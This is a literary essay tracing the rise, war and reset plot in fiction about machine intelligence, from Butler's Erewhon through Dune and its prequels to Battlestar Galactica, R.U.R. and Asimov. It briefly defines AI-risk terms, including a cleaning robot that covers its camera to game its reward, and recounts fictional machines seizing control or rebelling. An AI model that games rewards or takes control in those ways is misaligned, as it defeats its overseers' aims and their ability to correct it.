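# Rise, war and reset: how science fiction tells the story of machine intelligence, and whether the cycle can be broken

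## What is the story of rise, war and reset?

Rise, war and reset is a recurring plot in science fiction about artificial intelligence. People build thinking machines, a conflict over the machines wrecks society, and society starts again with less technology or none. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an early version. Frank Herbert made it the ancient history of a galactic empire in *Dune* (1965), and in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) the sequence happens several times. Near the end of that series a character asks whether it all has to happen again, a question most of these works eventually raise.

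In Butler's version, a traveller crosses a mountain range into an unknown country with roughly the technology of twelfth- or thirteenth-century Europe. A magistrate finds a watch on him, looks at it with hatred, and leads him to a museum full of broken steam engines, clocks and a railway carriage, all apparently several hundred years old. The traveller wrongly guesses that the country ran out of coal and iron. Much later he learns that, some five hundred years earlier, a writer had argued that machines were developing far faster than living things and would become humanity's masters. The country fought a long civil war over the argument, which reportedly halved the population, and the winners smashed the complicated machines and burned the books on mechanics.

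### The stages

The story starts with people building machines because they are useful, then finding that they cannot do without them. Much of Butler's argument concerns this dependence. In the treatise that starts the war in *Erewhon*, the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and humanity would be extinct in six weeks if all machines and all mechanical knowledge vanished at once. The reasoning is that steam power let the population grow, so withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of people overnight with no extra food. Blank, in *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI*, draws a general rule from these chapters that the more people need a thing, the harder it is for them to control it. Dependence also explains why the later stages are so violent, since a society that could give up its machines painlessly would hardly need a war to do it.

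The next stage is a break, when the use of machines turns into conflict. In *Battlestar Galactica* the change happens in the machines, called Cylons, some of which are metal and some indistinguishable from humans. Elstermann (2022) observes in *And All This Will Happen Again* that every time someone invents Cylons, the Cylons gain sentience, resent their enslavement and rebel. In *Erewhon* no machine does any of this. The treatise's writer says he fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are turning into something else, and he proposes to "nip the mischief in the bud". Herbert left the break in *Dune* vague for years, until a character in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) described people who felt repelled by how far machines guided their lives.

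The war or purge that follows is usually enormous. Herbert's Butlerian Jihad was a crusade that destroyed thinking machines and left a religious ban on them. In his glossary to *Dune*, which Blank quotes, it lasts 93 years. In *Battlestar Galactica*, only about 50,000 people from twelve planets escape the Cylon attack. Butler joked that in his civil war, the party that wanted to abolish machinery used every known improvement in weapons, and that the fighting produced several new ones.

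A reset follows the war, and in some works the sequence then begins again. Elstermann finds two rounds in *Battlestar Galactica* that run almost identically through "invention, enslavement, sentience, rebellion, attack, and flight". In the earlier round, humanlike Cylons on a planet called Earth build mechanical servants, which start a nuclear war. Two thousand years later, the same sequence happens between the human colonies and the robots they built. Her list fits the series closely, but it would not fit *Erewhon*, where nobody enslaves a sentient being and nobody flees. The looser stages (building and dependence, a break, a war or purge, a reset, and sometimes repetition) cover both works.

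### Uprising, purge and cycle stories

In an uprising story the machines attack or overthrow their makers. The classic case is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot" and in which artificial workers revolt and kill every human but one. In a purge story people destroy or ban the machines, whether or not the machines attacked anyone. *Erewhon* is a purge story, and so is *Dune* as Herbert wrote it. In a cycle story rise, war and reset happen more than once, through uprisings, purges or both.

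The line between an uprising and a purge can be hard to draw, because it depends on who struck first, and fictional accounts differ on that. After Herbert's death, his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson retold the Butlerian Jihad in a trilogy of prequels (2002–2004) as a revolt against machines that had already enslaved nearly all of humanity. The event kept its name and its result, but it was now a response to an uprising. In the *Mass Effect* video games (from 2007), an attempted purge causes an uprising. A people called the quarians try to shut down their robot workers, the geth, once the geth begin asking questions about themselves, and the geth fight back and win.

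The distinction affects whether a reader can tell if a story's machines were dangerous. In an uprising, the reader sees them kill people, but a successful early purge leaves the question open. The Erewhonians destroyed their engines because of a clever argument, before any engine had shown a will of its own, so neither they nor the reader can find out whether the purge, in which half the population died, prevented a catastrophe.

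The rise and destruction of thinking machines does not recur in *Dune*, although holy war does. Herbert's glossary refers to the Butlerian Jihad as the last jihad, which implies earlier ones, and Paul Atreides, the novel's hero, foresees another crusade in his own name, but that crusade has nothing to do with machines. *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (DiTommaso, 1992) also argues against reading *Dune* as a cycle story, because Herbert thought of history as linear and progressive and the recurring crusades show a species maturing in fits and starts.

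### What "reset" can mean

A reset can be a ban. The chief commandment of the Butlerian Jihad is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", and ten thousand years later people still obey it, on pain of death. The ban is selective, and Blank points out that Herbert's characters travel between the stars but do not own a pocket calculator. DiTommaso describes imperial technology as having come to a "specialized and codified halt", with an index of acceptable machines, while people trained themselves to do the forbidden work. One school specialises in mathematics and navigation, another in computation, and another in politics and selective breeding. He traces the rigid inequality of Herbert's empire partly to this training, since rank decides who gets it. In *The Engineered Messiah*, Aldemir and Ataseven (2026) argue that the ban on artificial intelligence left a vacuum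 which religious engineering filled. On either account, the ban produced a new kind of society organised around the absence of the machines, rather than restoring the one that existed before them.

Another kind of reset comes from lost knowledge. The human colonies in *Battlestar Galactica* build Cylons without knowing that their ancestors had done the same on another planet more than four thousand years before. Elstermann finds it surprising that a society able to cross the galaxy kept no usable chronicles. The Erewhonians, by contrast, stopped using machines but still knew about them. About three centuries after the war, when anger had subsided, scholars collected the surviving fragments and wrote treatises on what each had been for. They studied steam engines as an English antiquarian might study flint arrowheads, with no intention of building anything.

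In the space-travelling versions, survivors often go into exile. Some leave a ruined planet and start again on another, as both humans and Cylons do in *Battlestar Galactica*. Others never settle, like the quarians, who live aboard a fleet of ships after losing their home to the geth.

People can also choose a simple life. At the end of *Battlestar Galactica*, the survivors reach prehistoric Earth, send their ships into the sun and take up farming and hunting, because one of them hopes that leaving everything behind will break the cycle. Elstermann doubts this will work, because the settlers never discuss which technologies, such as medicine, might be worth keeping, and by throwing everything away they add to the forgetting that helped cause the earlier wars.

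Her objection applies beyond this one series. A ban preserves the warning, but someone has to enforce it, and it may outlast anyone's memory of the reasons for it. If people forget instead, they lose the means of building the machines, at least for a while, but they also lose the warning. If people will sooner or later reinvent the machines, such a reset does little more than delay their return.

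The table lists three of these works alongside *The Matrix* (films from 1999 onward), in which machines keep most of humanity in a simulated world, and the main plot of *Mass Effect*, in which ancient machines called Reapers periodically wipe out advanced civilisations.

| Work | Who starts the conflict | What is lost | What rule or memory remains | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | People, persuaded by a treatise | Half the population, complex machines, books on mechanics | A ban, and a museum of wreckage | Not in the novel |
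| *Dune* | People, in Herbert's own novels | Computers, thinking machines, conscious robots | A religious commandment | No |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | Cylons, against the makers who enslaved them | Twelve planets and all but about 50,000 of their people | Scripture about recurrence, with the actual history forgotten | Yes, and the ending leaves another round possible |
| *The Matrix* | Unknown in the first film; human governments in *The Animatrix* (2003) | Sunlight, the Earth's surface, most people's freedom | The last human city remembers the war but not its own earlier destructions | Yes, under the machines' management |
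| *Mass Effect* | The Reapers, about every 50,000 years | Every advanced spacefaring civilisation | Ruins, warnings, and plans for a weapon | Yes, until the player's final choice |

### Four terms from the study of AI risk

The vocabulary researchers use for the dangers of real AI does not match these plots exactly, but four of its terms help describe what goes wrong in a given story.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover the camera. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or resenting anyone, unlike the Cylons, who rebel with a grievance they are aware of.

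*Misuse* means that people use AI to do harm, and the system may be doing exactly what they ask. Kennedy (2021), in *The Softer Side of Dune*, describes the time of the Butlerian Jihad as one "when machines were used to enslave humankind", which could mean that people used the machines to enslave others. Destroying a misaligned machine removes the thing that had the wrong aims, but if the machine was misused, its owner is still free to find another tool.

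*Gradual loss of human control* is the possibility that people hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the decisions back. This can happen without a battle or a hostile machine. Butler's treatise is mostly about this possibility, and Blank also reads it as saying that the threat comes from losing control over the decisions that shape human life, rather than from killer robots. Many people in the treatise even look forward to machines being in control, expecting the machines to look after them as kindly as people look after horses and dogs.

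An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Most stories of rise, war and reset stop short of extinction because somebody has to be left to start again. A war that kills nearly everyone is horrifying, but it is not an existential catastrophe in this sense if humanity fully recovers. The machines in *The Matrix* would cause an existential catastrophe if they kept humanity in their simulation forever, however many people were alive inside it, because the loss would be permanent.

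### Escape for the characters, and escape for everyone else

Whether the cycle can be broken is two questions. One is whether the characters can escape it, which depends on the rules the writers make for their world. At the end of *Battlestar Galactica*, two figures resembling major characters walk unseen through modern New York and discuss whether its inhabitants will repeat the cycle. One bets that they will not, arguing from the law of averages that if a complex system repeats for long enough, "eventually something surprising might occur". Viewers can ask whether the series justifies that hope, or whether the settlers went about things the wrong way. They cannot use the answer to estimate the odds for any real society, because the writers decided each time that the war would return.

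The same scene leads to the other question, which concerns people outside the story. The camera moves from the two figures to a television report on advances in robotics, and the series ends with real footage of increasingly humanlike robots. Elstermann takes this to imply that the audience's world is already well into the next round of the cycle. Others have connected *Dune* to the real world in the same way. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* describes the Butlerian Jihad as feeling "increasingly like a premonition rather than plot point". Taken literally, that is fictional evidence, which means treating a story's events as if they showed what would happen in reality. Herbert invented the Jihad, which, among other things, removed computers from a novel he wanted to fill with trained human minds.

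Outside fiction, whether the cycle is broken depends on what people do. Writers can tell other stories about machine intelligence, readers can enjoy the old one without treating it as a forecast, and governments can decide what to permit on better grounds than fiction. Developers have a further problem that Butler could not have foreseen. AI language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including stories in which machines turn on their makers.

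## Where did the pattern come from?

Samuel Butler made an early proposal to destroy machines before they overtake people while he was farming sheep in New Zealand. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) had fascinated him. According to R. A. Streatfeild, who edited Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler defended Darwin's theory in a dialogue for *The Press*, in Christchurch, in December 1862, and Darwin admired it enough to send it to a magazine editor in the hope of a reprint. *The Press* published Butler's proposal on 13 June 1863, in a letter signed Cellarius that applied evolution to machinery.

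Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* describes machines as a new kingdom of life that arose after the vegetable and animal kingdoms, beginning with the lever and advancing to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. People take the place of natural selection by keeping the designs that serve them and abandoning the rest. They are creating their own successors and giving them more self-regulating power every day. Butler expects these successors to feel no jealousy or greed, and to treat people kindly because they will need someone to feed and mend them. Yet in his last paragraph he calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that people are already slaves.

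The call for war comes abruptly, because nothing earlier in the letter suggests that the machines would be cruel. Cellarius cannot bear the thought of humanity coming second. In his war, people would strike first, against machines that could not fight back, and Butler kept this one-sided attack when he turned the letter into fiction.

### The argument of "The Book of the Machines"

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and then expanded it again into "The Book of the Machines", which *Erewhon* presents as a treatise by one of the country's most learned professors.

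The professor begins with the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. Anyone who saw it then, knowing no science, would have denied that conscious creatures could ever come from it. They did, so consciousness was once new, and he sees no reason to think the animal mind is the last kind to appear. Another may arise, as different from an animal's mind as an animal's is from a plant's. He thinks it will appear in the higher machines.

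A steam engine does not look conscious, so he compares it with plants, which do not look conscious either. A fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. He argues that if such behaviour involves a little consciousness, an engine's behaviour may too. If it involves none, then human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones too. Either way, we can infer little about future machines from the dullness of present ones.

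He is alarmed by how fast machines are changing. The human body took many millions of years to reach its present form, while the more advanced machines are, on that scale, creatures of "the last five minutes". He asks what they will become if the world lasts another twenty million years, and he doubts that human abilities will improve fast enough to keep up. He argues that people should destroy the more advanced machines now, even though they are harmless, because later they may be unable to.

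Much of the rest of the treatise answers objections. One is that machines can never be alive because they cannot reproduce. The professor replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, so people may do for machines what bees do for clover. Another objection is that an engine has no will, since it must run when the steam is up, while its driver can stop whenever he pleases. The professor answers that the driver chooses to stop where his employers have told him to, and that he obeys them because they provide him with food and warmth, which also keep the engine going.

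The professor's critics point out that machines exist only because they are useful, and that people will scrap any machine that stops serving them. His best reply is that people do the scrapping, but competition leaves them little choice about it. Anyone who neglects the best machinery falls behind those who use it, and suffers for it. Machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so he says they have "got man to do their struggling for them". The phrase makes machines sound cunning, but competition would have the same effect even if no machine wanted anything.

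The professor's case for a purge has a large gap. He shows at most that nobody can rule out conscious machines, yet he recommends "infinite suffering" now to prevent them, without asking how likely they are. The public preferred his view to that of a rival Erewhonian writer, who described machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If machines are parts of people, there is no second race to fear. The rival did worry, however, that machines would protect weak people from competition and so let humanity degenerate.

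### A war among people

The professor asked his country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the previous three hundred years, though he would have liked to go back another two hundred. After years of wrangling, the parties settled on 271 years, just long enough to include a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. The law forbade all further invention and treated offenders as if they had typhus fever, one of the worst crimes in Erewhon. One chapter places these events four hundred years before the traveller's visit, and another places them five hundred years before. In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler blames such inconsistencies on the Erewhonians.

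The purge plunged the country into misery, and the reaction against it nearly succeeded. The long civil war between the machinists and the anti-machinists killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, wiped out their opponents and burned the engineers' workshops along with the books. They would have destroyed every remaining tool if the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion had not opposed carrying the new principles to their logical conclusion. Butler is making fun of professors here, but he also gives them credit. By keeping some tools, the Erewhonians escaped the extinction that the treatise had predicted within six weeks for people with no machines at all. By the time scholars went looking for broken engines as antiquities, no sane person would have wanted to use one.

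No machine rebels in this history. All the deaths in Butler's war come from people killing one another over a prediction. The treatise mentions rebellion only by humans, against the machines' "infant power". The professor does write that neglected machines will smash themselves and everyone within reach, but a burst boiler would do the same. Even the people in the treatise who are willing to live under machine rule expect no fight, because they think the change will be too gradual to offend anyone. Readers can easily read a robot war back into *Erewhon* because later writers gave machines grievances and armies, and Frank Herbert apparently named his Butlerian Jihad after Butler.

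### How far was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin, which upset Butler. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he denied it, calling his theory about machines "obviously absurd" and saying he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make nonsense plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defended Christianity by comparing it with the workings of nature. In the preface to the novel's second edition that June, he repeated the denial and hinted at the target without naming it. The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that Emma Darwin's diary records a visit from Butler eight days after the letter.

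The letter is not quite conclusive, because Butler feared he had insulted his hero and so had a reason to play down what he wrote. But the novel supports it. The traveller calls the treatise "reasoning, or unreasoning", and straight after the machine chapters he describes the Erewhonians as easily led. He then tells how a prophet once persuaded them to give up meat, and how a philosopher later extended the argument to vegetables. Alongside these stories, the machine war looks like another case of people arguing themselves into misery.

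Butler, however, kept returning to the idea for nearly ten years. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he said he still liked the parts of the book he had rewritten heavily. He also recalled a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view" and became the basis of a passage in *Erewhon*, apparently the one about limbs. That view led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he considered sound. If the passage was the one about limbs, the argument he came to take seriously grew out of the reply to the professor.

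Butler probably did not believe that machines would become conscious and rule, and he plainly thought the purge was foolish. But the points about dependence and competition don't require machines to be conscious. A population that has grown by using steam power, for example, cannot safely give it up.

Butler also decided what became of the ban. In *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later* (1901), the traveller returns in disguise, and the first Erewhonians he meets are two professors, one of them carrying a watch. In the town where the magistrate had confiscated his own, he sees strength-testing machines at a chemist's shop and concludes that the state has repealed the edicts. Butler gives the repeal one sentence, in his description of the street. A far bigger change is that the Erewhonians now regard the traveller as the child of the sun, because he left on his first visit in a balloon and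 they took this for a miracle. Butler ties their credulity to the earlier purge. The Erewhonians had spent centuries erasing all knowledge of their former culture, so hardly anyone could recognise a flying machine. One sceptical woman who had known the traveller guesses that the balloon was a machine of a kind "which we have lost the art of making".

The ban lasts about two hundred years after the anger behind it fades, then disappears within twenty years. The sequel is a satire on how religions begin, so it has no new war over machines. But the ban had left people ignorant as well as safe, and their ignorance caused separate harm.

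### Collapse and revolt

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), dependence on a machine destroys a civilization without a war. Humanity lives underground, one person to a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music, medical care and something like video calls. Vashti, a lecturer, rarely leaves her room and hates physical contact. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface without a permit, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. Over the following years, people begin to worship the Machine and its instruction manual. Then the repair apparatus starts to fail. Odd noises spoil the music, and the bathwater smells. People complain to committees and, when nothing happens, get used to the faults. Nobody understands the system as a whole, and when it stops, the people underground die.

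Forster said he wrote the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early visions of heaven. His Machine does give people everything they ask for, and it has no aims of its own. The disaster happens because people have lost every skill that might have replaced it. Butler made the same point about steam power, but combined it with talk of evolving minds. A few exiles survive on the surface. Vashti, close to death, predicts that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow. Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson, and Forster ends the story without settling who is right.

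The revolt in this pattern comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes workers from artificial flesh, and "robot" comes from *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour. Domin, who runs the company, expects the robots to make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. Instead, workers riot, governments buy robots as soldiers, and women stop having children. Helena, a visitor who marries Domin, pities the robots and persuades a scientist at the factory to make some of them more human. Those robots come to hate their masters and lead the revolt. Meanwhile, Helena has burned the only instructions for making more robots, hoping to save humanity from the ones that exist.

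The robots spare one man, a builder named Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. They cannot reproduce, so they beg him to rediscover the formula, but he can't. In the last act he watches a male and a female robot each offer to die in place of the other. He takes this as proof of love and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Civilisation starts again without the human race, so *R.U.R.* ends much closer to extinction than *Erewhon* does. Čapek later wrote that he had been more interested in the people than in the robots. All his human characters have decent reasons for what they do, and humanity is already dying out, for lack of children, before the robots revolt.

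### Asimov's objection

When Isaac Asimov began writing about robots in 1939, American magazines had printed so many stories about robots revolting that the plot bored him. He gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the fear that any artificial being must eventually turn on its maker. The name fits Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) only loosely. Her creature starts to kill after its maker has abandoned it and everyone else has driven it away. It then asks for a companion, but Frankenstein tears up the half-finished female because he fears that the pair would breed "a race of devils", and the creature kills again. A reader could reasonably blame Frankenstein's conduct rather than the creation of artificial life itself. Asimov was complaining about people who ignore the maker's conduct and treat the catastrophe as inevitable.

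Asimov assumed that manufacturers would build safeguards into robots, just as they put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires. He stated these safeguards in full in "Runaround" (1942) as the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

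The stories are mostly about what goes wrong anyway. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool, not knowing that the pool is dangerous. The robot's makers have given it an unusually strong sense of self-preservation. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong instinct balance, and the robot circles the pool while the engineers' protection from the sun decays. One of them walks out into danger so that the First Law overrides both. The robot malfunctions, but it is not hostile to anyone.

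Asimov kept the fear of robots in his stories but treated it as a human problem. In *I, Robot* (1950), trade unions and religious groups campaign against robots, and most governments ban them from Earth except for research. This is a purge story, but unlike *Erewhon*, it assures the reader that the machines are safe. Asimov's answer to the fear depends on that assurance. He could stipulate that engineers know how to write a permanent law into an artificial brain, and in later stories he trusted such robots to guide humanity. Someone who doubted the stipulation would have a reasonable fear of robots.

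### Where the repetition comes from

None of these works shows the cycle repeating, although Vashti's prediction and Alquist's Adam and Eve suggest it could. The idea that the world ends and starts again is far older and originally had nothing to do with machines.

In the Norse myth of Ragnarök, preserved mainly in Icelandic texts of the thirteenth century, gods and monsters kill one another, fire covers the earth and the land sinks into the sea. The land then rises again, green. A man and a woman who sheltered in a wood repopulate the earth, and the surviving gods find the old gods' golden game pieces in the grass. The myth includes war, reset and leftover antiquities, but the texts describe this sequence happening once and do not make clear whether the new world will also end. Hindu cosmology explicitly describes a repeating cycle, in which the world declines through four ages and is then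 renewed. Some Stoic philosophers held that fire periodically consumes the universe, after which everything happens again in the same order.

In these accounts the cycle is part of the order of the universe, and people can do little except live through it. Plato's *Timaeus* adds a human element when an Egyptian priest explains that floods and fires have destroyed peoples many times, and that in Greece only those who cannot read survive. The Greeks therefore begin again like children, remembering only one of many floods. Historians have looked for entirely human causes. Ibn Khaldun, writing in North Africa in the fourteenth century, argued that hardy groups with strong loyalties conquer settled states, grow soft in a few generations of luxury and fall to the next such group. In the twentieth century Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee compared whole civilisations, looking for similar patterns.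 Their schemes are much easier to dispute than a myth, because a historian who wants to find a cycle can choose where each civilisation begins and ends.

Walter M. Miller Jr. brought this kind of history into science fiction about technological collapse. During the Second World War he had flown in the bombing of the abbey of Monte Cassino. His novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) follows an abbey in the American desert for well over a thousand years after a nuclear war. The survivors blame learning for the war. In what they call the Simplification, mobs burn books and kill scientists, then anyone who can read. An engineer named Leibowitz becomes a monk and founds an order to hide and copy the books that remain, but a mob kills him too.

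The first part takes place six centuries later, when a young monk spends fifteen years making an illuminated copy of a circuit diagram he does not understand. The second part takes place another six centuries later, when a monk builds an electric lamp and a secular scholar comes to study the abbey's records. By the third part, people have spaceships and nuclear weapons again, and they use the weapons. The abbot asks whether humanity is "doomed to do it again and again and again".

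The only thing in Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* that resembles a thinking machine is the abbot's Autoscribe, a dictation device that garbles his letters. A ban on clever machines like the one in Butler's *Erewhon* would not have prevented Miller's second war. The Simplification was a harsher purge than Butler's, and it delayed the next war by perhaps twelve hundred years, during which people stopped remembering the first war as a real event and came to know it as scripture. The monks share some responsibility, since they preserved the knowledge that helped others rebuild. As the new war begins, the order loads its records onto a starship bound for the human colonies, and a departing monk tells himself that the knowledge is no curse unless people pervert it.

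## What was the Butlerian Jihad, and was it a war against machines?

Frank Herbert published *Dune* in 1965, six years after *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, and set it in an empire where the results of a purge, the Butlerian Jihad, had lasted for more than ten thousand years. He never narrated the Jihad itself. His six Dune novels, which end with *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), describe it in a glossary entry, a passage in an appendix and scattered remarks by characters, most of whom know it only as history or scripture.

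The glossary defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that lasted from 201 to 108 B.G. ("before Guild"). The empire counts its years from the founding of the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on travel between planets. Herbert uses "jihad" and "crusade" interchangeably. *A Butlerian Hauntology*, an article on the Jihad and Islamic responses to artificial intelligence, examines this habit. The appendix describes "two generations of chaos" in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and adopted a new principle, "Man may not be replaced."

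The novel's first chapter explains what the machines had done, which neither passage does. In it, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women who train their minds and bodies and meddle in politics, comes to test the fifteen-year-old Paul Atreides. She tells him that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." Paul recites in reply the commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. She thinks scripture should instead have forbidden a machine that *counterfeits* a human mind. Her version is closer to "Man may not be replaced", since a counterfeit is something people accept in place of the real thing.

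The enslavers in her account are human. People let machines think for them, and this allowed the machines' owners to enslave them. In AI risk terms, a gradual loss of control made misuse easy. Popular Science and SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* both describe these "other men" as a ruling class of technocrats. That is a reasonable guess, but Herbert gives them no name or history.

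Paul's son, Leto II, is the nearest thing to an eyewitness because he inherits the memories of his ancestors. In *Children of Dune* (1976) he relives the Jihad as a man eager to smash any machine that imitates human awareness. He hears a preacher tell a congregation that humans must set their own guidelines, that machines cannot do this, and that the faithful are dumping "the things which destroy us as humans". In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), after ruling the empire for some 3,500 years, Leto explains that the Jihad targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says humans had set the machines to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make judgments. He later argues that the real danger of such machines is that they increase the number of things people can do without thinking.

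### The case against a robot war

*Dune notes*, a collection of quotations and arguments on the essayist Gwern's website, argues from these passages that the Jihad was never a response to robots trying to exterminate humanity. The sermon is its best evidence, because someone rallying survivors against killer robots would talk about staying alive and would hardly complain that the robots were unfit to set human guidelines. "Man may not be replaced" would also be an odd lesson to draw from nearly being slaughtered. In *Chapterhouse: Dune*, the Bene Gesserit leader Odrade attributes the force behind the Jihad to "mob motivation", which people fighting off extinction wouldn't need.

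Some of the other evidence is weaker. In *Dune Messiah* (1969) Herbert describes a fencing machine that still carries a taint of old immorality: "Once, they'd been guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains." "They" more likely means the fencing machines, but *Dune notes* takes it to mean humanity and concludes that the machines had guided people rather than herded them into pens.

*Dune notes* gives another argument, in ten steps, that no machine ever enslaved humanity and tried to kill it. It relies on Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memories. She has come to distrust her husband Duncan Idaho, a Mentat (a person trained to do a computer's work), and she longs for "a compliant machine" instead, because "You could never distrust a machine." Alia remembers the Jihad, so if such a machine had existed, she would know that machines can be treacherous, yet she believes they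 cannot be. The logic is neat, but Alia is unreliable, because by this point the memory of a dead ancestor is taking over her mind. A person can also wish for an obedient machine while knowing that earlier ones disobeyed.

Even without those two passages, the novels strongly suggest that the war was between people. Herbert's characters blame it on human dependence, on the people who profited from that dependence and on a religious reaction against both. His glossary includes conscious robots among the targets, and he never establishes that they were harmless, but he doesn't describe any fighting back. If people were using the machines to rule others, they presumably fought to keep them, which would make the Jihad a civil war like the one in *Erewhon*.

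### Omnius

Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson's prequel trilogy tells a different story. Twenty ambitious people, calling themselves the Titans, conquer a complacent empire by exploiting its dependence on machines. After about ten years in power, they begin moving their brains into armoured mechanical bodies so they can keep ruling. A century after the conquest, one of them gives a computer network too much autonomy, and the network, Omnius, seizes control from all of them. It then rules most of humanity for about nine hundred years, with only a league of free planets holding out.

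The revolt begins when Erasmus, a robot who experiments on human slaves, kills the infant son of Serena Butler, one of his captives. The slaves on Earth rise up, and the free humans destroy the planet with nuclear weapons to eliminate the copy of Omnius there. Near the end of the war, Omnius spreads a virus that kills 43 per cent of the people on the infected worlds. The humans respond by bombing every planet the machines hold except one, killing all the slaves on them along with the machines. Two decades later, they defeat the machines on the last planet, Corrin.

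The trilogy also has a purge, although it begins when the machines have almost lost. Rayna Butler, a relative of Serena's who survived the virus as a child, leads a movement that smashes anything resembling a thinking machine, including medical equipment that patients badly need, though its followers keep their spaceships. The famous commandment comes from her in this version.

The prequels are partly consistent with *Dune*, since the Titans fit the Reverend Mother's line about "other men with machines". But by the time of the Jihad, the Titans have served Omnius for centuries. Destroying Omnius frees everyone it enslaved, whereas in Frank Herbert's version destroying the machines would leave in place the attitude that had given their owners power. The prequels also trace the human schools that replaced computers back to a machine, Erasmus, who spends decades training a human boy to think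 efficiently and calls him his Mentat.

The HBO series *Dune: Prophecy* (2024), set about a century after the war, follows the prequels. Its first episode opens with a flashback to towering war robots firing blue beams at soldiers. Spry notes in *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?* that Frank Herbert's books instead describe something closer to over-reliance on machines, which tempted people to dominate those without them. The scene that best explains the ban comes later in the episode, when a young prince lets loose a toy robot lizard at an engagement ceremony. Guests scream and scramble out of its way, because owning such a machine is a capital crime. A soldier, Desmond Hart, stabs it with his dagger. The boy's father, a duke, thinks people make too much of the old war and that society may one day need thinking machines again. The emperor lets the matter drop,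 but Hart kills the boy before the episode ends.

### Whose Jihad is it?

Brian Herbert and Anderson defend their prequels by saying that they worked from Frank Herbert's notes. In an Amazon interview reproduced in *Dune notes*, Brian Herbert recalls a lawyer telling him, years after his father's death, about two keys to safe-deposit boxes, which led to notes for an unwritten seventh novel. Anderson adds that Brian then found boxes marked "Dune Notes" in his garage, and that the pair used much of this material for their "House books", an earlier set of prequels about the generation before Paul. The publisher also describes their account of the war, *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), as based on Frank Herbert's notes.

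A reader can't learn from these statements what the notes contain about the Jihad. Sceptics quoted in *Dune notes* point out that Frank Herbert said the first novel existed entirely in his head until he typed it. Another contributor replies, fairly, that even if Herbert kept no notes in 1965, he might have kept some twenty years later.

Willis McNelly, a friend of Frank Herbert's who compiled *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), made a competing claim. He recalled that the two had planned to write a prequel about the Jihad together and that Herbert had approved his outline before he died in 1986, but McNelly had no written notes from Herbert to support his memory. The prequel would have broadly followed the Encyclopedia's account, in which Jehanne Butler starts the revolt after discovering that the computer in charge of a hospital had aborted her healthy child. This version falls somewhere between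 the other two, since a machine does something terrible on its own authority, but only because people had put it in charge.

The dispute affects how the whole series ends. *Chapterhouse: Dune* closes with an old couple, Daniel and Marty, who appear to be Face Dancers, a breed of shape-changing servants, now free of their masters. Brian Herbert and Anderson finished the series with *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007), which they said followed the notes for the seventh novel, and they revealed the couple to be Omnius and Erasmus. *Dune notes* treats this as a contradiction and suggests that the new authors introduced the machine enemy, a readily available cliché, though only the notes could settle that. Omnius's return for a second war makes the extended series a cycle story, unlike Frank Herbert's six novels.

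### "It ain't gonna happen"

Frank Herbert also wrote a guide for people buying their first home computer, *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), with the computer professional Max Barnard. According to Apple II Bits' *Without Me You're Nothing*, the book replaces jargon with familiar words, so that input becomes "information" and memory becomes "storage". Touponce (1988), in *Frank Herbert*, explains that the title is meant to be the programmer speaking to the computer, although it sounds like a taunt from the machine.

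*Dune notes* quotes passages in which Herbert calls talk of computer intelligence defeating human intelligence a "scare story", and possibly the most important barrier to the spread of useful personal computers. He writes that it makes good drama, "but it ain't gonna happen." He objects to the term "electronic brains". He blames how people use their tools and the beliefs they invest in them, and he questions the power structures that have grown up around computer systems.

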